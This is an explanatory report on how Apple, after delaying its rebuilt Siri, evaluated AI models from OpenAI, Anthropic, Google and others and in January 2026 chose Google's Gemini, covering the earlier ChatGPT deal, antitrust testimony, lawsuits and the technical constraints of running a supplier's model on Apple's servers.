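# Apple's search for an outside AI model before choosing Google Gemini

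## Why did Apple need another company's AI model?

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple would base its next generation of AI models on Gemini, Google's family of models. In a joint statement on Google's blog (2026), the companies wrote that Apple had found Google's technology the most capable foundation for its models after "careful evaluation". They added that the new models would help power a more personalized Siri later that year.

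Apple's voice assistant, Siri, began as an independent app. Apple bought the company behind it and released Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. In its first years Siri mostly set timers, played music, read out the weather and handled texts. Within a few years, Google and Amazon had assistants that felt far more advanced, according to *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, a May 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek article by Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett. Most public knowledge of Apple's internal troubles comes from that article and Bloomberg's other reporting. Both rely on anonymous employees and executives, and Apple declined to comment on the article.

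Newer assistants run on foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and then uses as the base for many features. Apple calls its own family the Apple Foundation Models. Models in the same family can differ a great deal. TidBITS's *Apple Turns to Google’s Gemini to Power Siri and Apple Intelligence* points out that the Gemini models in Google's chatbot app are much more capable than the ones that write summaries above Google's search results. The number of parameters, which are the values inside a model that are set during training, is a rough measure of the model's size but not of its quality.

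Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. Many of them use small models that run on the phone or computer itself. Heavier requests go to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that use Apple's own chips. Apple (2024) promised that these servers never retain or expose a user's data and that independent experts can inspect their code. A cryptographic check also keeps a device from connecting to any server whose software Apple has not publicly logged. Apple carried these promises into its search for a supplier. Engadget's *Apple may power Siri with Anthropic or OpenAI models amid AI struggles* relays a Bloomberg report that Apple asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to train versions of their models that could run on Private Cloud Compute.

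### The promise of June 2024

Apple announced Apple Intelligence on June 10, 2024, at its yearly conference for software developers. The announcement included a version of Siri with three new abilities.

- Personal context: a user could ask when her mother's flight lands, and Siri would find the flight details on her device and check them against live flight tracking.
- Onscreen awareness: a user who has just received a friend's new address in a message could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card.
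- Actions inside apps: a user could tell Siri to send Saturday's barbecue photos to a particular person, and Siri would do it without further taps.

Apple also let Siri pass some questions to ChatGPT with the user's permission, but ChatGPT was an optional add-on and provided none of the three abilities.

Accounts differ on how much of this worked in June 2024. Ulanoff (2025) interviewed Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, a year later for *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. Federighi said that Apple had a first version running before the conference and was highly confident of delivering it by December, or by spring at the latest. Gurman and Bennett's sources described the demonstration as videos of an early prototype, showing what Apple thought the system would consistently be able to do. Both accounts can be true, because software that runs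 well enough to film may still fail too often to ship.

Apple advertised the iPhone 16, which came out in September 2024, with a Siri feature that no customer had. In one television advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café some months earlier, and Siri answers at once.

### The delay and its causes

Apple's internal target for the new Siri was April 2025, according to Gurman and Bennett. Some weeks before that, Federighi tried a test version on his own phone and found that many of the advertised features did not work. On March 7, 2025, Apple told the news site Axios that the features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to roll them out "in the coming year" (*Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). Apple later confirmed that this meant 2026 (Spoonauer, *Apple WWDC Interview*, 2025). Apple also withdrew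 the advertisements.

Federighi's explanation, the fullest that Apple has given on the record, concerns Siri's architecture, or how its parts fit together. He said Apple had planned two versions. Engineers spent months improving the first, V1, but concluded that its limits would keep it from meeting customers' expectations for quality, so they moved to V2, a "deeper end-to-end architecture". Federighi denied that this meant starting over. He said V1 was roughly half of V2, and Apple was now extending the new design across all of Siri.

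Employees gave Gurman and Bennett a messier account of what seems to be the same problem. To get the new features out quickly, Apple had split Siri in two, with old code handling familiar jobs such as alarms and new code handling requests that draw on personal data. Individual features could look good on their own, but serious problems emerged once engineers merged the code and tested the pieces together. One team member described hundreds of bugs, with three more appearing for each one fixed.

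Siri's poorly joined parts gave Apple a reason to rebuild it, but they don't by themselves explain why Apple would use a competitor's model. In the spring of 2025, Apple's Zurich office was still building a replacement for the hybrid Siri entirely on Apple's own models. The case for an outside model rests on a separate claim, that Apple's models were too weak.

Here the evidence is thinner, and it all comes from unnamed sources. Before the June 2024 conference Apple was testing a chatbot internally, and company data described to Businessweek showed ChatGPT to be at least 25 percent more accurate on most types of query. Gurman and Bennett's sources offered several reasons for the gap:

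- Apple started late. One senior executive said that Apple Intelligence "wasn't even an idea" before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.
- It bought graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train large models, slowly and in small numbers. By the time it wanted more, Amazon, Microsoft and others had taken much of the supply, and training went more slowly as a result.
- Its privacy rules gave its researchers less access to customer data than their counterparts at Google, Meta or OpenAI had. They leaned more on licensed datasets and on artificial data.

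Two pieces of evidence suggest that Apple's own models may have been good enough, but both are weak. By May 2025, according to the same article, some Apple executives thought the internal chatbot was on a par with recent versions of ChatGPT. No published test supported that opinion, and within weeks Bloomberg reported that Apple had approached outside suppliers. In August, Federighi told employees that the rebuilding of Siri had "given us the results we needed", according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI* (Tsai, 2025). But he was describing the rebuilt Siri as a whole, which could run on another company's model.

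### What a larger model adds

Apple's model for Private Cloud Compute had 150 billion parameters and its on-device model had 3 billion, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*. The article summarizes a Bloomberg report that the model Google would supply had 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times as many as Apple's cloud model.

A model with more parameters can store more of the facts and patterns it learns in training, and larger models have generally made fewer mistakes in working out what a request requires. The difference may be barely noticeable on a single easy request, but it grows with the number of steps. For example, to tell a user when their mother's flight lands, an assistant must identify the mother in the user's contacts, find the message that mentions the flight, extract the right flight number and date, and look up the arrival time.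 An error in any of these steps would make the answer wrong.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A request with *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A four-step request succeeds 66 percent of the time if each step is 90 percent reliable, 81 percent at 95 percent reliability, and 96 percent at 99 percent. For eight steps, the success rates are 43, 66 and 92 percent. A gain of a few percentage points per step, barely noticeable in a chatbot's single reply, can therefore determine whether people trust an assistant to act for them.

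Robby Walker, who then managed the Siri team, told staff in March 2025 that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025). As an illustration, an assistant that had to complete four steps, and got each one right 90 to 95 percent of the time, would succeed about that often. However, Walker's figures do not separate the model's errors from bugs in the surrounding code, and a better model would fix only the model's errors.

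Under the reported arrangement, Google's model would take over two functions where such errors do the most damage. The planner decides how to carry out a complex task, and the summarizer condenses the information Siri has gathered. Apple's own models would keep some of the other work.

The eightfold difference in size is a difference in total parameters, which does not show how much computing each model does per request or how well it performs. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the model into specialized sub-networks and activates only a few of them for each piece of text. 9to5Mac's *Here's how the Gemini-powered Siri will likely work under the hood* estimates that a 1.2-trillion-parameter model of this kind might use only 75 to 150 billion parameters at any moment, though nobody had reported the actual design of Google's model. The same article says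 that Apple's cloud model already uses a form of the technique, and that its 150 billion parameters is a rumored figure.

### New managers for Siri

Apple replaced the executive in charge of Siri in the same month as the delay. John Giannandrea had come from Google in 2018 to run all of Apple's AI work and reported directly to Tim Cook, the chief executive. On March 20, 2025, Bloomberg reported that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to "execute on product development", according to MacRumors' *Vision Pro Creator Taking Over Siri After Apple Intelligence Setbacks* (2025). Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, took over Siri and would report to Federighi. Apple told its employees about the change that same day, according to Fortune (2025).

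Gurman and Bennett's sources disagreed about how much Giannandrea was to blame for the failure. Some said he did not push hard enough for money or results. Others said Federighi had resisted large investments in AI for years. Giannandrea told colleagues that the marketing and advertising teams had hyped unfinished features.

The duties Giannandrea kept may matter more to the choice of a supplier than the ones he lost. He still oversaw AI research and the development of Apple's large language models, the foundation models that work with text. Siri's managers were therefore no longer responsible for building Apple's models. This suggests they had less reason to defend those models against a rival's, an inference that fits later events. Rockwell went on to oversee the project, reportedly codenamed Glenwood, that looked into outside models for Siri. Engadget also interpreted the approach to Anthropic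 and OpenAI as a reflection of the new leadership. Then in July 2025 Ruoming Pang, the executive in charge of Apple's models, left for Meta, which further weakened the in-house alternative.

### What the delay cost

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in a federal court in California in March 2025, and other customers followed. They argued that Apple had advertised Siri features that did not exist, so buyers had overpaid for their phones. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had always said that they would arrive over time (Berg, 2026, *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*).

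The parties settled for $250 million, and the customers' lawyers submitted the agreement to the court on May 5, 2026. It covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max, or any iPhone 16 model, between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. Each valid claim pays $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people file. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that the customers' lawyers now expect about $61. The judge gave preliminary approval on July 17, 2026. The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that the settlement is not an admission of liability. The final hearing is due on February 24, 2027, and nobody will be paid before then.

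Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple was planning to pay Google about $1 billion a year, so the settlement equals about three months of those payments. It does not resolve separate lawsuits by shareholders, who allege that Apple misled investors about when the new Siri would arrive.

### Timeline of the search

- June 10, 2024: Apple announces Apple Intelligence, the new Siri and the ChatGPT option.
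- March 7, 2025: Apple postpones the new Siri features.
- March 20, 2025: Bloomberg reports that Rockwell is replacing Giannandrea as head of Siri.
- June 2025: Federighi explains the move to a second architecture and declines to give a release date.
- June 30, 2025: Bloomberg reports that Apple is considering models from Anthropic or OpenAI for Siri.
- July 7, 2025: Bloomberg reports that Pang is leaving Apple for Meta.
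- August and September 2025: Bloomberg reports on a possible partnership with Google, as *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* notes.
- November 5, 2025: Bloomberg reports that Apple and Google are finalizing an agreement worth about $1 billion a year.
- January 12, 2026: Apple and Google announce their collaboration.
- February 2026: The Gemini-powered Siri features slip again, according to the chronology in Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*.
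- May 5, 2026: Lawyers for iPhone buyers ask the court to approve the $250 million settlement.
- May 2026: OpenAI reportedly considers legal action over the ChatGPT deal, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership*.
- June 8, 2026: Apple (2026) introduces the rebuilt assistant under the name Siri AI.

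## Whom had Apple approached earlier, and why did ChatGPT come first?

Apple began negotiating with outside AI companies more than a year before it had to postpone the new Siri. It held talks with Google and OpenAI in early 2024, and in June it announced that Siri could hand some questions to ChatGPT. That deal was for an optional chatbot, whereas in 2025 Apple was looking for a model to run Siri itself. The two are easy to confuse because news reports and executives have described both as AI that "powers" the iPhone's features.

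### What the ChatGPT deal covered

iDrop News' *Why Apple Chose Google’s Brain Over OpenAI’s Ambition* describes ChatGPT as a fallback for Siri. When a user asks what to cook with salmon, lemons and tomatoes, for example, Siri's own software identifies the type of request and finds that it has no good answer. Siri then asks permission to send the question to ChatGPT. If the user agrees, OpenAI's model writes the reply and Siri shows it. Users could also use ChatGPT to write text, analyze images and create pictures in some of Apple's other features.

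Siri does not use ChatGPT for requests that depend on personal data, such as the one about a mother's flight. This is why Apple could release the ChatGPT option in December 2024 and still have to postpone the new Siri three months later.

An optional chatbot is also fairly easy to replace, or to offer alongside a competitor's, because it only has to receive a question and return an answer. Changing the model underneath Siri requires retesting every feature that uses the model.

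Apple said in its June 2024 announcement that people could use ChatGPT through Siri for free and without an account, and that OpenAI would not store their requests. Subscribers could connect their accounts to get paid features. Bloomberg reported that month that neither company was paying the other for this, and that Apple considered access to its users worth at least as much as money. Apple did take a cut of the subscription revenue that came through its platforms, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*, which relays a later Bloomberg report. OpenAI has since complained that the deal brought in far less than it expected.

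### The 2024 talks with Google

On March 18, 2024, Bloomberg reported that Apple was negotiating to license Gemini for some of that year's new iPhone features. Apple planned to use its own models for other features but wanted a partner for generative functions such as creating images, according to Rappler's summary of the report. Fox Business' *Apple, Google in talks for Gemini to power iPhone AI features* notes that Apple had already discussed the same idea with OpenAI.

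Documents from the US Justice Department's lawsuit over Google's dominance in online search later confirmed Apple's talks with Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had operated an illegal monopoly, and in April and May 2025 he heard evidence on what the company should have to change. The government wanted to stop Google from paying Apple and others to be their default search engine. It also feared that Google would use Gemini to get around such an order, so it asked for evidence about Google's AI deals.

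One exhibit is an email exchange between Cue and Schindler (2024), *Apple Google AI Terms*. Eddy Cue runs Apple's services business, and Philipp Schindler is Google's chief business officer. On March 17, the day before Bloomberg's report, Cue sent Schindler a list of terms that he had tried to keep "simple and clean". The public copy blacks out most of them but shows two:

- The agreement would not be exclusive. Apple could add other models while it ran, both its own and those of other companies.
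- Apple alone would control the user experience, including how people signed up for a subscription.

Schindler replied two days later that Google was working through the points and had a few technical issues to check, and the two men arranged to meet in person. The mention of subscriptions suggests that Cue had in mind a branded Gemini service that users could pay for, since a model running unseen beneath Siri would not need a sign-up page.

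Google sent its own proposal on April 30. Neal Pancholi, a partnerships director at Google, emailed it to Adrian Perica, who handles Apple's corporate deals, and Perica passed it on to Cue and Apple's general counsel. The legible part, in Perica and Pancholi (2024), *discussion materials for 4-30*, has two conditions. Apple would have to promote Gemini when it first brought outside generative AI into its products, and refer users to Gemini wherever it chose to use an outside AI service and Gemini could respond.

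The second condition conflicts with what Cue had asked for. Apple could still have answered requests with its own model, but any request it sent to an outside company would have had to go to Gemini if Gemini could handle it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT would have received only the rest. Apple might have kept the right to sign other suppliers, but it would have had little use for that right.

Apple and Google also bargained over money. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), Apple asked for a share of Gemini's revenue in April 2024, and Google countered with a share of net revenue and a gradually shrinking share of subscription income. The filing argues the government's side but cites testimony and exhibits for each point. The public version omits the percentages.

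Under either offer, Google would have paid Apple, but by late 2025 Apple was reportedly going to pay Google. The reversal makes sense because the deals had different purposes. Apple could charge a company for putting its chatbot inside Siri, since the company would gain new users, some of whom might subscribe. Apple has to pay for a model that powers Siri itself, because supplying one doesn't bring the company customers of its own.

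### What Cue said under oath

Cue testified on May 7, 2025, that there had been a "bake-off" with Google before Apple chose ChatGPT. He said that Google's term sheet "had a lot of things Apple wouldn’t agree to" and had not agreed to with OpenAI. Siegler's *Apple Hits Google's Battleship* quotes Bloomberg's courtroom report of the testimony.

This is the most direct evidence of how Apple weighed one AI supplier against another, because Cue took part in the negotiation and was speaking under oath. His quoted words concern only contract terms. "Bake-off" implies that Apple also compared the products, but the report does not specify what Apple tested, which product did better, or which of Google's terms Apple objected to. One likely objection is the requirement to refer users to Gemini, since it would have defeated the first condition on Cue's list.

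Cue had an interest in the outcome of the case. According to The Star's *Apple tries to save US$20bil Google search deal by saying it’s unnecessary* (2025), Google paid Apple roughly $20 billion a year to make Google's search engine the default, and Cue was in court to defend that arrangement. Presenting AI as a market in which Google could lose helped his case, and Google pointed to ChatGPT's win at Apple as a sign of competition. But the emails of March and April 2024, written a year before the hearing, show the same disagreement.

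According to TechSpot, Cue also said that Apple had talked with OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic about adding AI search to its Safari browser. Those talks were about alternatives to Google's search engine that users could choose, so they are not evidence that Apple was considering the three companies' models for Siri.

### Why OpenAI accepted Apple's terms

OpenAI had fewer ways than Google to reach phone users. Google makes Android, which runs most non-Apple phones, and had been signing agreements with Samsung and Motorola to put the Gemini app on their devices. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI's own talks with Android phone makers had stalled. He had the impression that the phone makers did not think OpenAI could pay them as much as Google did.

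In a deposition for the same case, Turley said OpenAI made the deal with Apple because it had been "existentially worried" about being locked out of both Google's and Apple's devices. The Justice Department concluded that OpenAI had given up hope of distribution on Android, but the department had reason to stress this part of the testimony because it was trying to show that Google's contracts shut out competitors. Still, Turley's account explains why OpenAI might accept conditions that Google would not.

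An unnamed OpenAI executive, whom The Next Web quotes from Bloomberg, said Apple also held out a large reward during the 2024 talks, comparing the opportunity to its search deal with Google. The executive said OpenAI had been told to take a leap of faith. The executive spoke in 2026, when OpenAI was considering legal action against Apple, and Apple's account may differ.

Quality may also have mattered. ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot in early 2024, and iDrop News cites an unnamed person who said Apple later chose Gemini after Google had closed the gap with OpenAI in model performance. If that account is right, OpenAI was ahead when Apple made its first choice. This evidence is much weaker than the emails and testimony about terms, and it doesn't show how much the gap mattered to Apple in 2024.

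### Pichai's testimony and the second round of talks

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had testified a week before Cue, on April 30, 2025. Vasant (2025), in *Google CEO slams forced sale of Chrome as 'de facto' divestiture*, reports what he said about Apple:

- He and Tim Cook had several calls in 2024. Cook wanted to understand Google's plans for its AI technology, and "as part of that, we talked about Gemini app distribution".
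- After Apple signed with OpenAI, Cook told Pichai that Apple planned to add other AI providers in 2025.
- Pichai hoped to sign an agreement with Apple by the middle of 2025.

Judge Mehta asked whether Apple would install Gemini as an app or make it available in places such as the browser. Pichai replied that Gemini might be a provider that powers Apple Intelligence, and mentioned that Apple's devices already send certain queries to ChatGPT. Despite the word "powers", he seems to have been describing a second optional chatbot. Reuters' *Google hopes to reach Gemini deal with Apple this year* (2025) likewise describes a plan to include Gemini in Apple Intelligence, and notes that there was no agreement yet.

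According to the US Department of Justice's summary of testimony from Google's other witnesses, Apple approached Google again on February 5, 2025, about a month before it announced the Siri delay. Within two days the companies were holding weekly technical meetings, because Apple wanted Gemini ready for the devices it would release that fall. Nick Fox, a Google executive, testified that Google was interested in an integration like OpenAI's. The agreement Pichai hoped for therefore had a different purpose from the January 2026 deal and was not an early version of it, although months of technical meetings may have made the later deal easier to reach.

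Siri still had no Gemini option by the middle of 2025. Gruber (2025) recalled that Craig Federighi had publicly named Gemini as a possible partner at the June 2024 conference, and wondered whether the companies had been waiting for Mehta's decision, which came in September 2025. This explanation is reasonable but speculative. By August 2025, Bloomberg was reporting that Apple and Google were discussing using Gemini as the model to power Siri, which may have made a separate chatbot deal less urgent. The Next Web reported that Apple was still testing Gemini as an optional chatbot in May 2026, along with Anthropic's Claude.

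### Meta and Anthropic

There is less evidence about other American companies in 2024, and it comes from unnamed sources. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had discussed adding Meta's AI model to Apple Intelligence and that Anthropic had been in similar talks. Bloomberg then reported that the contact with Meta had been brief and that Apple had dropped the idea months earlier, partly because it did not consider Meta's privacy practices strict enough. If that is right, Apple ruled out a supplier partly on privacy grounds even for an optional chatbot that would receive only what users agreed to send it.

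### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, says that it "sought an integration" of its chatbot, Grok, with Apple Intelligence and that Apple refused, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration*. In August 2025, xAI and the social network X, which Musk also owns, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas, alleging that they had conspired to dominate the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. xAI argued that Apple's deal with OpenAI deprived Grok of queries from a vast number of iPhone users.

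Apple and OpenAI replied that their deal was not exclusive and that nothing prevented Apple from adding other chatbots to Siri. Other evidence supports them on exclusivity. Cue had insisted on a non-exclusive agreement in his email to Google, and the OpenAI executive who complained to Bloomberg also said the partnership was never meant to be exclusive. But Apple could have refused xAI without an exclusive contract, and ChatGPT was still the only chatbot built into Siri when xAI sued, more than a year after the announcement.

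Judge Mark Pittman declined to dismiss the case. On September 14, 2026, X and SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then called, dropped their claims against Apple and cannot file them again (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). They did not disclose the settlement terms. The next day, OpenAI asked the court to let it see the agreement, arguing that it might undermine the remaining allegations. The court refused, finding the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The claims against OpenAI continue. No court has ruled on whether Apple turned xAI away or why.

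### A separate supplier for China

Apple could not offer the ChatGPT option in mainland China, where OpenAI does not provide its service and companies must register generative AI services with the authorities before opening them to the public. Apple therefore needed a local partner. The Information reported in February 2025 that Apple had first worked with Baidu but found its progress disappointing, and that it had also considered Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek before settling on Alibaba. It reportedly passed over DeepSeek because the company lacked the staff and experience to support a customer as large as Apple. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, confirmed the choice that month at a conference in Dubai, saying that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and picked his. The names of the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them come from unnamed sources.

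## How did Apple compare the candidates in 2025?

Apple's comparison of models for Siri itself ran from the spring of 2025 into the fall. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg described it in four main reports, published on June 30, August 22, September 3 and November 5. Each step happened some time before it was reported, and Bloomberg seldom specified when. Nearly every other article on the subject relays one of these reports, so even a widely repeated detail may rest on the same few unnamed people.

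### June: the first tests

Mike Rockwell and Craig Federighi started the project, according to Bloomberg passages quoted in iDownloadBlog's *OpenAI or Anthropic could rescue Siri, proving Apple’s incompetence in AI*. Rockwell had taken over Siri only in March, so the first tests probably took place within about three months. According to Apple World Today, he asked his team to test whether Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini handled basic requests better than Apple's own models.

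After several rounds of testing, Rockwell and other executives concluded that Anthropic's technology was the most promising for Siri. Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate deals, then opened talks with Anthropic about using Claude. Gurman later said in a podcast interview, quoted in MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026), that Apple had been "going to rebuild Siri around Claude".

Apple had tested Gemini from the start, although later headlines made Google look like a newcomer in August. Both heise online's *Siri U-turn* and The Decoder list Gemini among the models in the first tests. But as of June, Apple seems not to have asked Google to build a version for it. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025) names only Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that Apple had asked to train versions of their models for Apple's own cloud servers.

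Reports differ on how far OpenAI and Anthropic had got in adapting their models to Apple's machines. Bloomberg wrote that Apple had asked for the adapted versions, while MacRumors' *Apple Could Use ChatGPT or Claude to Power Siri* (2025) said that both companies were already training them. MacRumors was summarizing Bloomberg, so Bloomberg's more cautious wording is safer. If the adapted versions did not exist yet, Claude came out ahead in its ordinary form, and Apple still had to find out how well it would work on Apple's machines.

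Bloomberg's *Apple eyes AI boost with Anthropic or OpenAI* reported that the project was at an early stage and Apple had made no final decision. Apple was still actively developing a rival project that used its own models, known internally as LLM (large language model) Siri. It also planned to keep its own models for on-device processing whatever happened, so the outside companies were competing only for the work that Siri sends to servers.

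No company confirmed any of this at the time. Anthropic declined to comment, and Apple and OpenAI did not respond, according to Babu's Reuters article *Apple weighs using Anthropic or OpenAI to power Siri in major reversal*.

### Why Apple's servers were a test in themselves

A company that uses another company's AI model normally rents access to it. The developer keeps the model on its own computers or a cloud provider's, and the customer sends requests and receives answers without ever having a copy of the model.

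Apple asked the candidates for custom versions of their models that would run on Private Cloud Compute rather than on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025). iPhone in Canada's *Apple May Turn to OpenAI or Anthropic for Siri AI* (2025) adds that Apple believed keeping the models on its own servers would help protect users' privacy. heise online reports that the first tests therefore also covered whether the models could run there at all.

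To pass, a supplier would first have to provide the model's weights, which are its parameters after training. Anyone with the weights and the software to run them can use the model without its developer.

Someone would then have to adapt the model to Apple's chips. Developers of the largest models mostly train and run them on Nvidia's chips or, in Google's case, its own, and tune their software closely to that hardware. To move a model to different chips, engineers have to rewrite parts of the software and check that the answers are still as good and arrive fast enough for a voice assistant.

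Size is another obstacle. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes. At that precision, Apple's 150-billion-parameter cloud model would take up about 300 gigabytes of memory, and a 1.2-trillion-parameter model, the size Google reportedly agreed to supply, would take up 2.4 terabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the larger model to 600 gigabytes, but the lost precision may make its answers worse.

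MacStories' *Trying to Make Sense of the Rumored, Gemini-Powered Siri Overhaul* suggests that Google and Apple probably used a mixture of experts. That design reduces the computing for each piece of text but does little to reduce the memory needed, because the next piece may use any of the model's sub-networks. Apple would have to spread such a model across several chips or machines, or compress it heavily. Either change might make the model slower or less accurate than the version that had done well in the first tests, so Apple had good reason to ask for adapted versions before choosing.

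Apple's privacy promises for Private Cloud Compute added another condition, because they ruled out the records of requests that AI developers commonly keep to investigate misuse and faults. Any software from a supplier would presumably also have to be open to outside inspection. In the summer of 2025, heise online noted that it was unclear how far Apple could keep its existing privacy standard with another company's model.

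None of the reports describes a supplier objecting to these conditions, but suppliers would have had reasons to hesitate. A model's weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and every additional copy could leak. Apple was also developing competing models, and unless the contract ruled it out, Apple could improve them through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The supplier would also see little of how people used its model, and would have to assign scarce engineers to a version that only one customer could use.

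Apple would pay for servers and electricity. Siegler, in *Apple's Great AI Bake Off*, pointed out that this would cost Google much less than running the same models in its own cloud. Apple had already approved a multibillion-dollar budget for running its own models in the cloud in 2026, according to iDownloadBlog. A supplier could reasonably charge less because it had no servers to run, or more because it was giving up control of the model.

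Apple later relaxed the condition. The Gemini-based models it introduced in June 2026 run on Nvidia hardware in Google's cloud, according to Willison, although Apple still counts them as part of Private Cloud Compute. If Apple had accepted this a year earlier, the candidates would have faced an easier technical test.

### August: two versions of Siri

By August, Apple was building two versions of the new Siri. Linwood ran on Apple's own models and Glenwood on outside technology, and Apple was holding a "bake-off" to see which worked better, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI ‘bake-off’ underway* (2025).

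Building both versions takes far more work than sending the same questions to several models, but a complete assistant shows whether a model can work with the search system, the apps and the rest of Siri's code. Siri's earlier failures had appeared when engineers combined parts that worked well separately.

Siegler observed that Apple was running two contests, one between its own models and outside ones and another among the outside suppliers. The winning supplier could still get no contract if Apple decided that Linwood was good enough. The Reuters story *Apple in talks to use Google's Gemini AI to power revamped Siri* (Tuoi Tre News, 2025) reported that Apple was still weeks away from that decision.

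Linwood's prospects were changing too. Apple had reportedly begun testing its own trillion-parameter model, with more than six times as many parameters as its existing cloud model, while the team building its models was losing researchers. Nobody has reported whether Apple tried the new model in Linwood.

Google had also entered the second contest by August. Apple had recently asked it to explore building a custom model as the foundation of the new Siri, and Google had started training one that could run on Apple's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025).

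This change seems to have come from the negotiations rather than new test results. Bloomberg, as quoted by the blogger Reece, said that executives had long considered Anthropic the leading candidate, but that its financial terms led Apple to "broaden the search". Android Authority noted that Anthropic was still in contention.

### September: an agreement to test Gemini

Bloomberg's September 3 report, republished in full by Advisor Perspectives (2025), gives the most detailed account of the comparison. Apple and Google had formally agreed that week that Apple would test a Google model for Siri. Google had already delivered the technology, and the two companies were testing and fine-tuning it together (training the model further on examples of the work it would do).

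Bloomberg had reported only twelve days earlier that Google had started training the model. Training a very large model from scratch takes months, so Google had probably adapted an existing version of Gemini.

The joint work also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a model tuned for Siri has an advantage over one tested in its ordinary form. The September report does not mention similar joint work with Anthropic, though Apple had asked Anthropic for a custom version months earlier.

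The agreement came just after Judge Mehta's September 2 ruling, which let Google keep paying Apple to be the default search engine. 9to5Mac's *Google closer to powering new Siri and Apple’s AI search tool* attributes the earlier lack of a Gemini deal to the pending ruling. The ruling may have made the agreement easier to sign, but it cannot explain why Apple turned to Google, because Google was already training the model in August.

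By September, Apple was choosing a model for each part of Siri instead of one for the whole assistant. The table compares the candidates described by Advisor Perspectives with the plan that Bloomberg reported two months later, as summarized by 9to5Mac.

| Part of Siri | What it does | Candidates on September 3 | Plan on November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Interprets a request and decides how to respond | Gemini, Claude or Apple's models | Gemini |
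| Search | Searches the web or the user's data | Apple's models for the user's data | Not specified, but some Siri features stay on Apple's models |
| Summarizer | Combines the results into an answer | Gemini favored | Gemini |

The planner was therefore the part that Anthropic could still win in September, but by November it had gone to Google. According to 9to5Mac, Google won because of its price rather than its model's performance.

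Apple used its own models to search users' data so that, according to Bloomberg, outside technology would not process customers' information. This separation may have been incomplete, because the summarizer has to read what the search finds. If someone asks when their mother's flight lands, for example, the results could include details from private messages. If Gemini handled such requests, users' privacy would depend mainly on where the model ran.

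Rockwell led the work on Siri's new search features under Federighi. Eddy Cue's services unit and John Giannandrea's AI division were also involved. Robby Walker, who had managed Siri before Rockwell, was a key figure in the AI division. That division made Apple's own models, but Bloomberg did not say whether its staff helped to evaluate the outside ones. In November, Wccftech's *Apple Will Use A 1.2 Trillion-Parameter, Very Expensive AI Model From Google* again named Rockwell and Federighi as the leaders of Glenwood.

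The deadline had also tightened. In June, MacRumors expected LLM Siri to follow the delayed features and arrive with iOS 27 in the fall of 2026. By September, Apple planned to release the rebuilt Siri in iOS 26.4, as early as March. That left about six months, which favored a model Apple's engineers were already testing over one whose supplier was still negotiating.

### November: Google ahead of Anthropic

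In an early November column quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025), Gurman wrote that Apple had compared Anthropic and Google and decided that Anthropic "offered a better model" but that Google "made more sense financially". Gurman did not mention OpenAI. A person close to OpenAI later told the Financial Times that the company had decided that fall not to supply Apple with a custom model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026).

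Gurman's sentence is the main evidence for a final contest between two companies, but it may not describe a separate round of tests. The September report already said that Claude ranked above Gemini in quality in Apple's evaluations and that Google offered better terms. The November column repeats both points without a new result, so it could be summarizing the whole year.

On November 5, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Google were finalizing their agreement after "an extensive evaluation period". That period lasted more than seven months if it began when Rockwell took over Siri, or about two months if it began with the formal agreement to test Google's model.

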